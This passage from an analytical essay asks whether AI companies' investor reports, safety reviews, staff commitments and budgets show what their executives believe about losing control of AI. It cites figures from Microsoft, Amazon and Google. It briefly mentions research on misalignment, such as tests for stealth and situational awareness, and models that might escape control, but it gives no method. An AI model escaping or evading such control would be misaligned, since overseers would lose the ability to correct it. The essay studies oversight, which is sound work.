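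A company's score also depends heavily on the criteria used. An older review of company safety policies by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Microsoft 75%. Such a percentage means little by itself, but it can help to compare companies within the same assessment.

### Annual reports, staff and money

Annual reports to investors might seem a better guide than frameworks to what executives believe, because American law requires listed companies to describe their material risks and investors can sue if a report misleads them. Alphabet and Microsoft have warned in their reports for years that flawed or harmful AI could bring them lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations.

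These warnings are poor evidence of what leaders believe about loss of control. They cover harm to the company and its shareholders, so a danger to everyone appears only as a cost to the business. Nearly all companies would also include the warning whatever their leaders believed, because leaving out a risk is more likely to get a company sued than listing an unnecessary one. A report would reveal more if it included an estimate of the risk or a statement to investors that the company might hold back a profitable model.

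Commitments of staff and money are harder to fake. A company that puts its best researchers on alignment can't also have them improving its products, and this is a bigger sacrifice for leaders who don't believe in the danger. Spence's theory requires that difference for a signal to be credible.

The companies publish some figures about their safety work, but few of them help show what executives believe. Microsoft conducted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. It also supported more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses, over 30% of them related to AI agents, and more than 3,000 engineers attended its workshops on how agents can go wrong. The scale of this work counts against the idea that Microsoft's rules are only for show. But the reviews cover everything from fraud to emotional dependence on chatbots, and Microsoft doesn't say how many concerned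 a model that might escape control.

Amazon's figures have the same limitation. Amazon Science's *Building trust into AI* reports more than 70 responsible AI tools, over 500 research papers and tens of thousands of hours of staff training. Its examples of frontier risks are CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, which Amazon's leaders and framework also stress.

The best evidence of this kind for Google is its published research on misalignment, including tests for stealth and situational awareness. A lab doesn't need such research to sell a chatbot, and no law required it in early 2025. Dragan and colleagues also wrote that Google had "invested significantly" in the Frontier Safety Team, but didn't say how much.

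Even a budget would need context, because the same figure could be cited as proof of commitment or of neglect. Suppose a company spent $100 million a year on preventing loss of control (another invented number). That would pay for several hundred researchers and far exceed the budgets of most non-profits in the field. But if the company also spent $100 billion a year on data centres, its spending on preventing loss of control would be only 0.1% of that.

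The change in spending over time would be more informative. If Google published what it spends on alignment and control each year, outsiders could see how far it had followed Hassabis's call for perhaps ten times as much work on AI risks. Microsoft could do the same for containment, which Suleyman puts first. Neither company would have to reveal anything about how its models work, and rising spending would be better evidence of what its executives believe than another speech or another version of the framework.
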